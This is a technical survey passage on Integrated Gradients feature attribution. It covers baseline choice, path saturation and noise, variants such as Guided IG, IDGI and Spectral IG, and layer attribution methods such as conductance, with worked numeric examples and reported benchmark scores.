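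Baselines drawn from the data can reveal features that a black baseline misses. Sturmfels and colleagues altered MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit, from black for a 0 to white for a 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, highlighted the digit, and most people would consider its explanation better. IG with a black baseline would have missed the corner in every picture of a 0, because the corner is black there.

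### Blank text

In a language model, the features are the numbers in each token's vector, or embedding. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) mention three ways to blank out a token: a vector of zeros, the average embedding, and a special placeholder. The first two correspond roughly to the black and average-colour baselines for images.

A black baseline always gives black pixels zero attribution. A zero baseline for word embeddings avoids this problem because no ordinary word has an embedding of all zeros. However, such a vector probably never appeared in training, so the network's response to it is not guaranteed to be neutral, especially if its layers rescale every vector to a standard size.

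Another possible baseline is a text made only of padding tokens, which are normally added to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. Networks are normally set up to ignore padding, so they learn little in training about such a text. A baseline of zeros or padding also usually has the same length as the input, so the method cannot show whether the text's length affected the output.

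### Baselines with a neutral prediction

All these baselines are meant to represent an empty input, whereas Hentschel starts from the output. With no information about a particular case, the best prediction is the average outcome for a regression model and the frequency of each class for a classifier. This is the neutral prediction, f₀. In Hentschel's view, the standard question for an attribution is why the model predicts F(x) rather than f₀, and any other baseline brings in extra information.

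Usually many different inputs lead to the prediction f₀. Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG) averages IG over all of them, in proportion to how common they are in the data:

CIGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ from x′ to x, given that F(x′) = f₀]

Hardly any real example has a prediction of exactly f₀, so Hentschel gives each example the weight exp(−½(r/τ)²), where r is the gap between its prediction and f₀, and τ sets how quickly the weights fall off. τ is typically the fifth percentile of the absolute gaps. A final adjustment makes the weighted average prediction exactly f₀, so the attributions sum to F(x) − f₀. If f₀ lies outside the range of the model's predictions, no such weights exist, which Hentschel takes as a sign that the model is badly calibrated or that the data have changed.

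Hentschel compares the baselines on the model F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with both features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 2, so f₀ = 2. But the average input, (0, 0), has a prediction of 1, because the model is nonlinear. For this model, IG from a baseline x′ gives x₁ the change in (x₁ − 1)² and gives x₂ the change in x₂. At the input (0, 0), Hentschel's figures imply these attributions:

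| Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Gradients, all data | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| CIG, neutral predictions only | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

The average input can't serve as a useful baseline here because it is also the input being explained. The other two rows both account for a prediction 1 below average, but with different attributions. Expected Gradients attributes the whole difference to x₁, while CIG attributes almost half of it to x₂, because x₂ averages 0.44, not 0, among the inputs with a prediction near 2. Hentschel describes Expected Gradients as a biased estimate of CIG, with the right total but the wrong split, and regards the CIG split as real structure in the model.

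CIG assigns x₂ 44% of the attribution at this input, even though x₂ equals its average over all the data and the model only adds it to a term that contains just x₁. If we explain the two terms as separate models, (x₁ − 1)² is 1 below its average of 2 and x₂ is exactly average, so CIG gives −1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Adding these attributions input by input does not give CIG's attributions for the whole model. CIG therefore lacks IG's linearity, though it keeps completeness; Hentschel states that it inherits the axiomatic properties of IG. Linearity fails because changing the model changes which inputs count as neutral. Expected Gradients keeps linearity because its baselines do not depend on the model.

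In the example, CIG has the practical advantage of needing fewer baselines. Expected Gradients needs nearly four times as many for equally precise results, because CIG's baselines vary less than a random sample of the data.

Classifiers with many classes are harder to handle because the inputs must be close to neutral for every class at once. In theory, τ can shrink only as n^(−1/(q+4)), where n is the number of examples and q is one less than the number of classes. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, going from one example to a million would reduce τ by about 1.4%. Few photographs would have a near-neutral prediction, so CIG might have to average over confidently classified ones, much as Expected Gradients does.

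How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the model. Hentschel also tested a nearly linear model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, and found that all reasonable baselines gave broadly similar attributions. For a classifier of small handwritten digits, baselines drawn from data gave largely similar attributions in aggregate, but they still differed on individual images. An all-black baseline gave very different attributions. A companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), makes the same case for Shapley values, which also require a reference population.

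### How much the baseline changes the scores

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the image baselines with removal tests on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy. Baselines drawn from training images and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test replaced pixels with a blurred copy, as expected, since a baseline has an advantage when it matches the replacement value. They wondered whether uniform noise would do better still if the test replaced pixels with noise, but left that experiment to others.

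In another test, they removed a whole box around the centre of mass of each map. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than random maps, possibly because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. The article does not name a best baseline.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, give a more recent measurement. They ran IG and two methods with different paths, Guided IG and their own Spectral IG, on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18 network. Each method used three baselines: zeros, the mean of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the input. These are the DiffID scores, where higher is better:

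| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| Spectral IG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

Changing the baseline from zeros to a blurred image nearly doubles IG's score. Kim and colleagues emphasise that Spectral IG varies the least of the three methods and has the highest average. But the table also shows that comparisons between methods can depend heavily on the baseline. Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as IG with zeros, but its lead shrinks to about 0.01 with a blurred image, and Guided IG comes first with the mean.

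The paper's main comparison uses a baseline of zeros for IG. With that baseline, IG scores 0.1589 on ImageNet with ResNet18, well below the 0.3122 of Blur IG, which starts from a blurred image by design. Ordinary IG scores 0.3036 when it also starts from a blurred image. Much of the apparent benefit of Blur IG's more elaborate path may therefore come from its starting point.

The blurred baseline's high score warrants caution because the test covers only one network. The insertion test on which DiffID builds also traditionally starts from a blurred picture, so a blurred baseline may again benefit from matching the test. It is also unclear whether the "zero" baseline is black. Kim and colleagues describe it as a black image, and their published code fills the baseline with zeros at the point where the image enters the network. But many image models expect pictures with the average colour already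 subtracted, and for such a model an input of zeros is a uniform picture in the average colour.

### When the path is flat

Pramanik and colleagues present an example in which, they argue, IG fails. It is the function F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). Each point on the straight line has the form (−1 + α, −1 + α), so the number that enters the ReLU is

(−1 + α) + (−1 + α) − 2 = −4 + 2α

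This rises from −4 to −2, so it stays negative. The output and both slopes are 0 along the entire path, so IG gives both features an attribution of 0. But the features affect the function elsewhere. For example, the output is 0.1 at (2.1, 0). Pramanik and colleagues conclude that IG can miss a feature's influence when the path stays in a flat region.

Every method that satisfies completeness and symmetry gives the same answer as IG in this example, whatever path it follows. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so completeness requires the two attributions to sum to zero. Symmetry requires them to be equal, because swapping x₁ and x₂ doesn't change F and the two inputs have equal values at both ends of the path. Both attributions must therefore be zero.

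Pramanik and colleagues instead ask whether some change to the input would change the output. IG can answer this for a specific change if the baseline is the altered input. For example, on the path from the baseline (2.1, 0) to the input (0, 0), the slope is 1 only as x₁ falls from 2.1 to 2, so x₁ gets −0.1. This explains why the output is 0 instead of 0.1. The attribution to x₂ is 0 because x₂ has the same value at both ends.

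They also extend the argument to smooth activation functions, whose slopes in such regions are very small but not exactly zero. If all the slopes along the path are tiny, the output can change only a little between baseline and input, so small attributions correctly describe a small difference.

Their own method, HETA, adds the second derivatives of the output at the input, which measure how the slopes change. This would not help in the ReLU example, because the function is flat around (0, 0), so its second derivatives there are also zero. HETA also masks one token at a time and measures the effect. In the example, the result would depend on what replaces the feature, and setting it to zero would change nothing because it is already zero.

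The flat path in the ReLU example is a weaker objection to IG than the killer whale photograph, because the baseline and the input have the same output and the attributions correctly reflect this. The photograph and its baseline presumably have very different outputs, and IG has to divide the difference among the pixels that are not black.

### Is an explicit baseline a strength?

Researchers still disagree about whether the need to choose a baseline is a weakness of IG. Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, list it among the limitations of path methods. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, consider it a merit. They compare attribution to measuring a car's speed, which makes sense only relative to something else, usually the road. On this view, methods that multiply a gradient by an activation also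 need a reference point but do not state it, and a user who does not know it cannot interpret the result.

Cui and Fan defend an all-zero input as the baseline. They argue that people and networks both read an image from its pixel values, and that the implicit reference for those values is 0. They concede that the network's output for a black image is not zero. DETR, a network that finds objects in images, still draws boxes and assigns class scores when the image is completely black. They therefore set the baseline input to zeros and accept whatever the network returns for it as the reference output.

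Integrated Gradients (IG) explains only the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, which makes its attributions harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.3 for a black image. IG divides the difference of 0.6 among the pixels but does not explain the 0.3. The argument that 0 is the natural reference also depends on how the software stores brightness. A program that recorded darkness instead, with 0 for white, could produce the same predictions, but a baseline of zeros would then assign zero attribution to white pixels.

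An explicit baseline makes the comparison visible, and anyone can check whether F(x′) is a sensible reference by running a single forward pass on x′. However, F(x) and F(x′) alone are not enough to determine the attributions. In the earlier example of x₁x₂, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both give an output of 0 but produce different attributions.

Cui and Fan's defence therefore works when the baseline is a case the user wants to compare with, such as an accepted loan application. The user can then see which features differ and why the others get zero attribution. The defence is much weaker when the baseline is a software package's default, since the user may not care how a picture of a killer whale differs from an all-black image.

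## Noise, saturation and unrealistic points along the path

IG takes gradients at every point on the path from the baseline to the input, and researchers have found three separate problems along that path. On much of it the output hardly changes, yet the gradients there still contribute to the attributions. Gradients also have components that raise some attributions and lower others without changing the output. Finally, many of the points, such as a photograph at 30% brightness, are unlike anything in the training data. All three problems are present in the exact integral, so taking more steps does not remove them, though taking too few adds numerical error.

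### Stretches where the output is flat

IG handles saturation well only if most of the attribution comes from the part of the path where the output rises. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) checked this by splitting the path at α*, the first point where the output has covered 90% of the difference between F(x′) and F(x). They call the integral up to α* Left IG and the rest Right IG. By completeness, the Left IG attributions sum to 90% of the difference and the Right IG attributions sum to the remaining 10%.

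They ran this on 2,500 ImageNet images with a baseline of zeros and the logit as the score. The size of each part is the sum of its absolute attributions, and a similarity of 1 means that two maps are proportional:

| Network | Average α* | Size of Right IG ÷ Left IG | Similarity of full IG to Left IG | Similarity of full IG to Right IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
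| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In Inception-v3, the last 72% of the path accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but its attributions are about two and a half times as large in magnitude as those from the first 28%. Their sum is small because large positive and negative values cancel. Miglani and colleagues also split the path at the point where the output had completed 99% of its change, and the attributions from the later part (Right IG) were still larger in two of the three networks.

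Their variant, Split IG, keeps only the left part. To test it, they deleted pixels from the top of the ranking and then from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves. The area grew from 0.249 to 0.284 for Inception-v3, and by 11% to 17% for the other two networks. The maps also changed less when they added slight noise to the image. These gains are modest, but the method needs no extra computation.

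Split IG does not satisfy completeness, since its attributions sum to 90% of the difference, or linearity, because α* depends on the model. Left IG gives exactly the attributions that ordinary IG would give for the point at α*, which for Inception-v3 is on average the photograph faded to 28% of its strength. It therefore explains why the network recognises the faded copy, not why it recognises the original.

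A flat output can also hide two real influences that offset each other. One example is F(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Along the straight line, the output rises to 1 at the halfway point, then stays there because x₂ lowers it as fast as x₁ raises it. Full IG attributes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. Left IG attributes 0.9 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, even though setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2. Split IG can therefore discard real effects along with the noise.

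The size of the problem depends on the choice of F. When F is a probability p instead of a logit, the main part of its gradient is the logit's gradient times p(1 − p). This factor is close to 0 when p is close to 1, so it shrinks the gradients along the flat stretch when the prediction is confident, but not when p levels off at 0.6. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the path before they trust the total.

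### How noise enters an attribution

In one small step along the path, each feature's attribution changes by its slope times the distance the feature moves, and the output changes by the sum of these amounts. If two features have slopes of 5 and −5 and both move by 0.1, one attribution rises by 0.5, the other falls by 0.5, and the output does not change.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov and colleagues at Google found that the gradient in image models was about ten times as large as the rate at which the output changed along the path, so most of the gradient pointed in directions other than the path's. For a photograph of a house finch, gradients at different points on the path resembled one another. These surplus components therefore accumulated on pixels outside the bird instead of averaging out, as they would have if their directions had been unrelated.

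Their remedy, Guided IG, avoids large slopes by choosing the path as it goes:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the input, and credit each with its slope times the distance it moved.
4. Compute the gradient at the new point, and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

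The ideal path would minimise the sum of all absolute contributions. Finding it would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG approximates it by choosing the move that adds least to the sum at each step.

That rule can credit the wrong feature. Consider F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + 2x₂), again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). IG gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, in proportion to their slopes. If Guided IG moves one feature at a time, it starts with x₁, which has the smaller slope. When x₁ reaches 1, the output is at its maximum, so x₁ gets all the credit.

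Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the maps with human annotations of the object, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet with an Inception network and a black baseline, Guided IG scored 0.712 and IG 0.655. An edge detector that does not use the network scored 0.610. On 165 retina photographs, which a network had graded for diabetic eye disease, Guided IG scored 0.619, far below IG's 0.833 and also below the edge detector's 0.643.

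Adding anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path has to pass through, fixed this. With 20 anchors, the retina score rose to 0.863. Anchors also helped in a test that restores the highest-ranked regions of an image and measures how soon the network's confidence returns. On Open Images, another photograph collection, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.634 in this test, compared with 0.694 for IG, although it had matched the human annotations better. With 40 anchors, it scored 0.734. Without anchors, Guided IG thus seems better at highlighting the regions people would mark than those the network relies on.

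SmoothGrad, a simpler remedy that averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did at least as well as Guided IG on the annotations. It raised IG's score on the Inception network from 0.655 to 0.773, and Guided IG's to 0.776. Kapishnikov and colleagues think the two remedies remove much the same noise. In a later comparison by Kim and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, Guided IG beat IG on DiffID in six of nine combinations of dataset and network.

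Guided IG keeps completeness but loses linearity, because its path depends on the model. It is also slow for a single image because it needs each gradient to find the next point, whereas ordinary IG can compute all its gradients at the same time. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) reports starkly different Guided IG maps for the same image on a CPU and a GPU. Tiny rounding differences probably change which pixels fall in the lowest 10%, which makes the paths diverge.

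### Keeping only the part of each step that changes the output

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, leave the path alone and change what each step contributes. They split a step into a part that runs along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For small steps, only the first part changes the output, so they treat the second as noise and drop it. Their method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), works on any path:

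1. At each point, compute the gradient g and the change in output d from this point to the next.
2. Add d × gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²) to the attribution of feature i.

In the example with slopes of 5 and −5, d is 0, so IDGI attributes nothing to either feature. But IDGI squares the slopes, which discards their signs. With slopes of 5 and −4 and moves of 0.1, the output rises by 0.1. IG adds 0.5 and −0.4 to the two attributions, while IDGI adds about 0.06 and 0.04. IDGI therefore gives the second feature positive credit even though its move lowers the output.

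IDGI's formula also leaves out the distance that each feature moves. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), IDGI gives each feature 1/2, although x₂ never changed. Leaving out the distance removes the blind spot for black pixels, but the attributions no longer describe what differs between the baseline and the input. Because gᵢ depends on the units of feature i, changing those units also changes the attributions. This matters little for pixels but a lot for tables that mix features such as age and income.

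Yang, Wang and Bilgic acknowledge that IDGI lacks linearity. It satisfies the first sensitivity axiom only when the output rises along the whole path or falls along the whole path. Otherwise, the contributions of different steps can cancel.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic applied IDGI to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on 11 ImageNet classifiers, with 33,000 to 39,000 images for each. They reported large gains, and every insertion score improved. For InceptionV3, IG went from 0.348 to 0.478 and Guided IG from 0.368 to 0.460. With IDGI added to both, IG's straight path scored higher than Guided IG's adaptive path on all 11 classifiers. However, they did not run a deletion test. IDGI's maps tend to form patches, and spread-out maps do well on insertion anyway.

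Singhi and Kumari repeated the experiment on ten of the classifiers, writing much of the test code themselves because the public code was incomplete. They reproduced most of the improvements. The exceptions were Blur IG on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, where IDGI slightly lowered the insertion score (from 0.430 to 0.423 on ResNet101V2), and IG on ResNet152V2 in two other tests. They suggest that residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, may be responsible for these exceptions. Inconsistencies in the rerun could also explain them. Blur IG alone scored 0.430 on ResNet101V2 but 0.140 on the closely related ResNet152V2, whereas the original study reported 0.290 and 0.294, respectively.

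IDGI also needs more steps than IG. It assumes the output changes linearly from one point to the next, which holds only when the points are close together. On DenseNet169, IDGI's insertion score was 0.268 with 32 steps and 0.388 with 128, while plain IG stayed between 0.125 and 0.130.

Singhi and Kumari then compared the maps for an image and a JPEG-compressed copy, and found far smaller differences with IDGI than without it. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because they used the squared error, which also shrinks when the attributions themselves are small. IDGI's attributions are small because they do not contain large values that cancel.

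### Two proposals from 2026

The straight line brings in an image's main shapes and its finest grain at the same rate. Networks are sensitive to fine grain, so Kim and colleagues suspect that it causes much of the noise, and Spectral IG brings it in last. The method takes the difference between input and baseline as a grid of numbers and applies the singular value decomposition, which writes the grid as a sum of simple patterns:

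x − x′ = σ₁P₁ + σ₂P₂ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

In each pattern P, all rows are multiples of a single row. The patterns with large σ usually hold the broad shapes of a photograph. Pattern i starts to fade in at α = 0.6 × (1 − σᵢ/σ₁) and is complete when α has risen by another 0.4. The largest pattern enters between 0 and 0.4, a pattern with half its σ between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1.

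With a baseline of zeros, Spectral IG beat IG on DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and network, and ranked first among ten methods in seven of them. Its lead over IG nearly disappeared when both started from a blurred image. It took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG. In a small trial on text classification, Spectral IG scored below IG and came close only at settings that make its path nearly straight.

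Spectral IG satisfies completeness but not the 2017 symmetry axiom, although Kim and colleagues state that it preserves all of IG's axiomatic guarantees. They prove that if rotating or reflecting the image doesn't change the network's output, the attribution map rotates or reflects with the image. The 2017 axiom covers any two interchangeable features, and a four-pixel image provides a counterexample. Let the top row be 1, 1 and the bottom row 1, 0, with a black baseline, and let F be the product of the two top pixels. Those pixels have equal values in both the image and the baseline, and swapping them doesn't change F, so symmetry requires an attribution of 1/2 for each. Spectral IG gives about 0.28 to the left pixel and 0.72 to the right.

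The pixel values also no longer change in only one direction. The top left pixel rises to about 1.16 before it settles at 1, and the bottom right pixel, which is black in both pictures, brightens to about 0.4 and then darkens again. Spectral IG can therefore give a nonzero attribution to a pixel whose input value equals its baseline value, which no monotone path can do.

Path-Sampled IG keeps the straight line and changes the weights along it. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, place many baselines on the line between x′ and x, compute IG from each, and average. The IG from an intermediate baseline covers only the rest of the line. A gradient at α therefore counts only for the baselines that lie before it, and if they are spread evenly, that is a fraction α of them. The whole average reduces to one integral:

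(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

This takes no more computation than IG. Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradient consists of a smooth signal plus independent noise at every point, the variance of an attribution falls to a third. They confirm this by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three functions, each with three variables, but do not test it on a trained network.

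The weights also shrink the signal. For a linear model, they halve every attribution but reduce the typical size of the noise only to 58%, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the signal. Halving IG's attributions directly would also halve the noise, cutting its variance to a quarter. The assumption of independent noise also conflicts with the house finch result, where gradients along the path were similar.

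Path-Sampled IG also gives the most weight to points near the input, the part of the path that Split IG discards. For the one-ReLU network, with baseline 0 and input 2, x gets only 0.25 instead of 1. The method does not satisfy completeness, because its attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output along the path. If the path saturates early, that average is close to F(x), so the sum is small.

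### Points unlike any real input

A photograph at half brightness is still recognisable, but in text the points between baseline and input may not correspond to any token. For example, there may be no other tokens on the straight line from the vector for "good" to the vector for padding. A language model receives only the vectors of actual tokens, so its training did not determine how it should respond to the points in between.

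Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, route the path past real words. Their method works backwards from the input word:

1. Find the nearest words in the vocabulary and choose one of them as the anchor.
2. Check each coordinate of the anchor. If it does not lie between the current word and the baseline, replace it with the current word's coordinate, moved a small fixed fraction of the way to the baseline.
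3. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and continue from the anchor.

The second step makes every coordinate move towards the baseline. The Greedy version picks the anchor that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other version, MaxCount, picks the one with the most coordinates already in range.

They tested three small transformers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on three collections of film reviews. In one test, they removed the 20% of words ranked most important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. For DistilBERT on short reviews, it fell by 0.248 with IG's ranking and 0.310 with Greedy's. By their count, Discretized IG performed best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In four of those eight, though, another method scored better on one of the three faithfulness measures.

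It is less clear that realistic points produced the improvement. For DistilBERT on the short reviews, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell by about a third, so the points were still not words. MaxCount usually stayed closer to real words than Greedy, but Greedy scored better on average. For RoBERTa on long reviews, both versions moved the path closer to words but scored worse than IG.

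Discretized IG preserves completeness up to numerical error. It does not preserve symmetry, because the neighbouring words determine how each coordinate moves, so two coordinates with equal start and end values can take different paths. It also requires finding the nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary.

Images have no vocabulary, so methods for images need another way to find realistic points. Manifold IG uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild images from them. The codes form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. The method follows a geodesic, the shortest route along that surface, rather than mixing two images pixel by pixel. Enhanced IG draws a straight line between the codes.

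In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, neither method helped much. Manifold IG beat ordinary IG on DiffID in two of nine combinations, and Enhanced IG did so in three, all by small margins. On ImageNet with ResNet18, for example, Manifold IG scored 0.1596 and ordinary IG 0.1589. Kim and colleagues were promoting their own method, and the result may depend on the quality of the autoencoder. All the paths also started from a blank image, which is not a realistic photograph.

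Both methods require a second trained network, so the attributions depend on what that network learned as well as on the model under study. An autoencoder also reconstructs images imperfectly, so completeness holds only for the reconstructed image unless the path ends with a step from that image to the real one.

### How many steps are enough

Numerical error is easier to reduce than the other faults, but users often set the number of steps by habit. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, were the first to measure how attributions in language models vary with the number of steps. They found that it can change the results drastically and recommend choosing it separately for each input. A Japanese-language paper by the same four researchers, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる*, adds that the usual settings use more steps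 than necessary for over half of the inputs and too few for some others.

Image models seem to need fewer steps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applies IG to the activations of a convolutional layer to score concepts such as stripes. Its concept rankings with 20 steps and with 300 had a correlation above 0.998. For pixel attributions on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses 128 steps, chosen after comparing smaller and larger step counts with a 300-step reference.

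The number of steps needed varies more across language models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports that the error levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but fluctuated more for a Qwen model, which needed 1,000. These figures are not safe defaults for a new model.

One way to save computation is to use more steps only for the baselines that need them. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to language models with 128 baselines, uses 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. That is 28% of the steps needed to use 2,048 for every baseline, not counting the earlier runs and checks. Another way is to choose the points along the path to minimise the error, as Singhi and Swain (2024) do in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*. They report insertion scores up to 20% higher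 or up to a fourfold reduction in computation.

The completeness check takes at most two extra forward passes, but attributions can be inaccurate even when their total is close to F(x) − F(x′), because errors in different features can cancel. Take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The exact attributions are 1 and −1. With five steps, the sum gives 1.2 and −1.2. The total is 0, as completeness requires, but both attributions are off by 20%. Doubling the number of steps exposes the error, since the attributions change to 1.1 and −1.1.

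The check cannot show whether IDGI has used enough steps, because each step adds exactly the change in output that it covers. The total therefore matches F(x) − F(x′) with any number of steps, even though the individual attributions depend more on that number than IG's do. The only safeguard is to rerun IDGI with more steps and see whether the map changes.

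## Applying the method to hidden layers

Integrated Gradients can also score the units inside a network. Choose a hidden layer, call the part of the network below it H and the part above it G, and write

F(x) = G(H(x))

H turns the input x into a list of activations y = (y₁, …, yₘ), and G turns those activations into the score. G is a function of m numbers, so IG can treat the activations as G's inputs. The natural baseline is H(x′), the activations the network produces for the baseline input x′. The total to divide among the units is then G(H(x)) − G(H(x′)), which equals F(x) − F(x′).

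Attributions to hidden units account for the whole change in output only if every path from input to output passes through the chosen units, which often isn't the case in a transformer. Each transformer layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The neurons inside one MLP carry only some of the information to later layers, and the rest goes around them. For example, if F = x + y with y = 2x, and x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 3, but only 2 of that passes through y. Attributions to the MLP neurons therefore don't sum to F(x) − F(x′) unless the information that goes around them is also given a score.

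### Two senses of depth

Layer depth is how many layers the scored units are from the input. Network depth is how many layers the gradient crosses between the output and those units. In a 50-layer network, units in layer 45 have a layer depth of 45 and a network depth of 5, while the input pixels have a layer depth of 0 and a network depth of 50.

The deeper a hidden layer is, the fewer layers remain between it and the output, so IG has a shallower network to work through. The claim that IG does badly in deep layers is therefore close to the opposite of the claim that it does badly in deep networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) are referring to network depth when they call IG noisy on deep models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

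Late layers are also an easier case, because little of the network is left above them. If G is linear, with weights wⱼ, its slopes are the same everywhere, so every variant described below gives unit j the attribution wⱼ(yⱼ − y′ⱼ), where y′ⱼ is the unit's baseline activation. G is linear at the last hidden layer of many image classifiers when the score is a logit. Transformers usually have a nonlinear normalisation layer between the last hidden layer and the logits. Agreement between methods at a layer where G is linear is very weak evidence of how they behave in earlier layers.

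### A straight line, or the network's own route

Lower down, the variants disagree, and a small example shows by how much. Let one input x rise from 0 to 2 and feed two hidden units:

y₁ = min(x, 1), y₂ = max(x − 1, 0), F = y₁ × y₂

As x rises from 0 to 1, only y₁ changes, and as it rises from 1 to 2, only y₂ changes. The activations (y₁, y₂) go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output F goes from 0 to 1. The slope of F with respect to y₁ is y₂, and with respect to y₂ it is y₁.

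Layer IG draws a straight line between the two activation vectors and applies the usual formula to G:

LayerIGⱼ = (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂yⱼ at the point y′ + α(y − y′)] dα

The product and the line are the same as in the earlier x₁x₂ example, so each unit gets 1/2. But no value of x produces the line's midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), because y₂ is still 0 when y₁ is 0.5. Layer IG can therefore take its slopes at combinations of activations that the lower half of the network never produces.

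Conductance avoids this by moving the input in a straight line and following the activations wherever they go. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it as the part of IG's attribution that flows through a unit. For input feature i and unit j, that part is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂yⱼ × ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

By the chain rule, adding these numbers over all the units of a layer gives IGᵢ. Their sum over all the input features is the conductance of unit j.

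This looks expensive, since it needs the slope of every unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then noticed that most of the work cancels. The sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ over all inputs is simply the rate at which yⱼ changes as α grows, so

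Conductanceⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂yⱼ × (dyⱼ/dα) dα

The calculation multiplies the slope at each step by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step, then adds up the results. This takes about as much compute as ordinary IG. The formula also shows that conductance is a path method applied to G, along the curve that the activations trace.

In the example, this curve runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). As on the bent path for x₁x₂, the first unit to change gets 0 and the second gets 1. Conductance credits the unit that is changing while the output rises. y₁ reaches 1 before the output starts to rise, so it gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it.

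The curve can also double back, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. Suppose y₁ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 while y₂ climbs steadily from 0 to 1, with F still equal to y₁ × y₂. Conductance gives y₁ an attribution of 1/4 as it rises and −3/4 as it falls, because y₂ is larger by then, for a total of −1/2. Layer IG would give y₁ zero, because its activation is 0 at both ends. Conductance can therefore assign nonzero attributions to units that match their baseline, but the two end states alone can't explain those attributions.

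Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for conductance partly by showing how simpler scores go wrong. One of these, internal influence, averages the slope along the path but doesn't multiply it by the change in activation. If a unit computes y = −x and the output is y, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Conductance gives the unit −1, but its internal influence is +1. Gradient × activation can overshoot instead. If the output is max(y − 1, 0) and y rises from 0 to 1.1, the output rises by only 0.1, yet the slope times the activation is 1.1. (Their own version of this example puts y just below 1, where the slope is 0 and the score is correct.)

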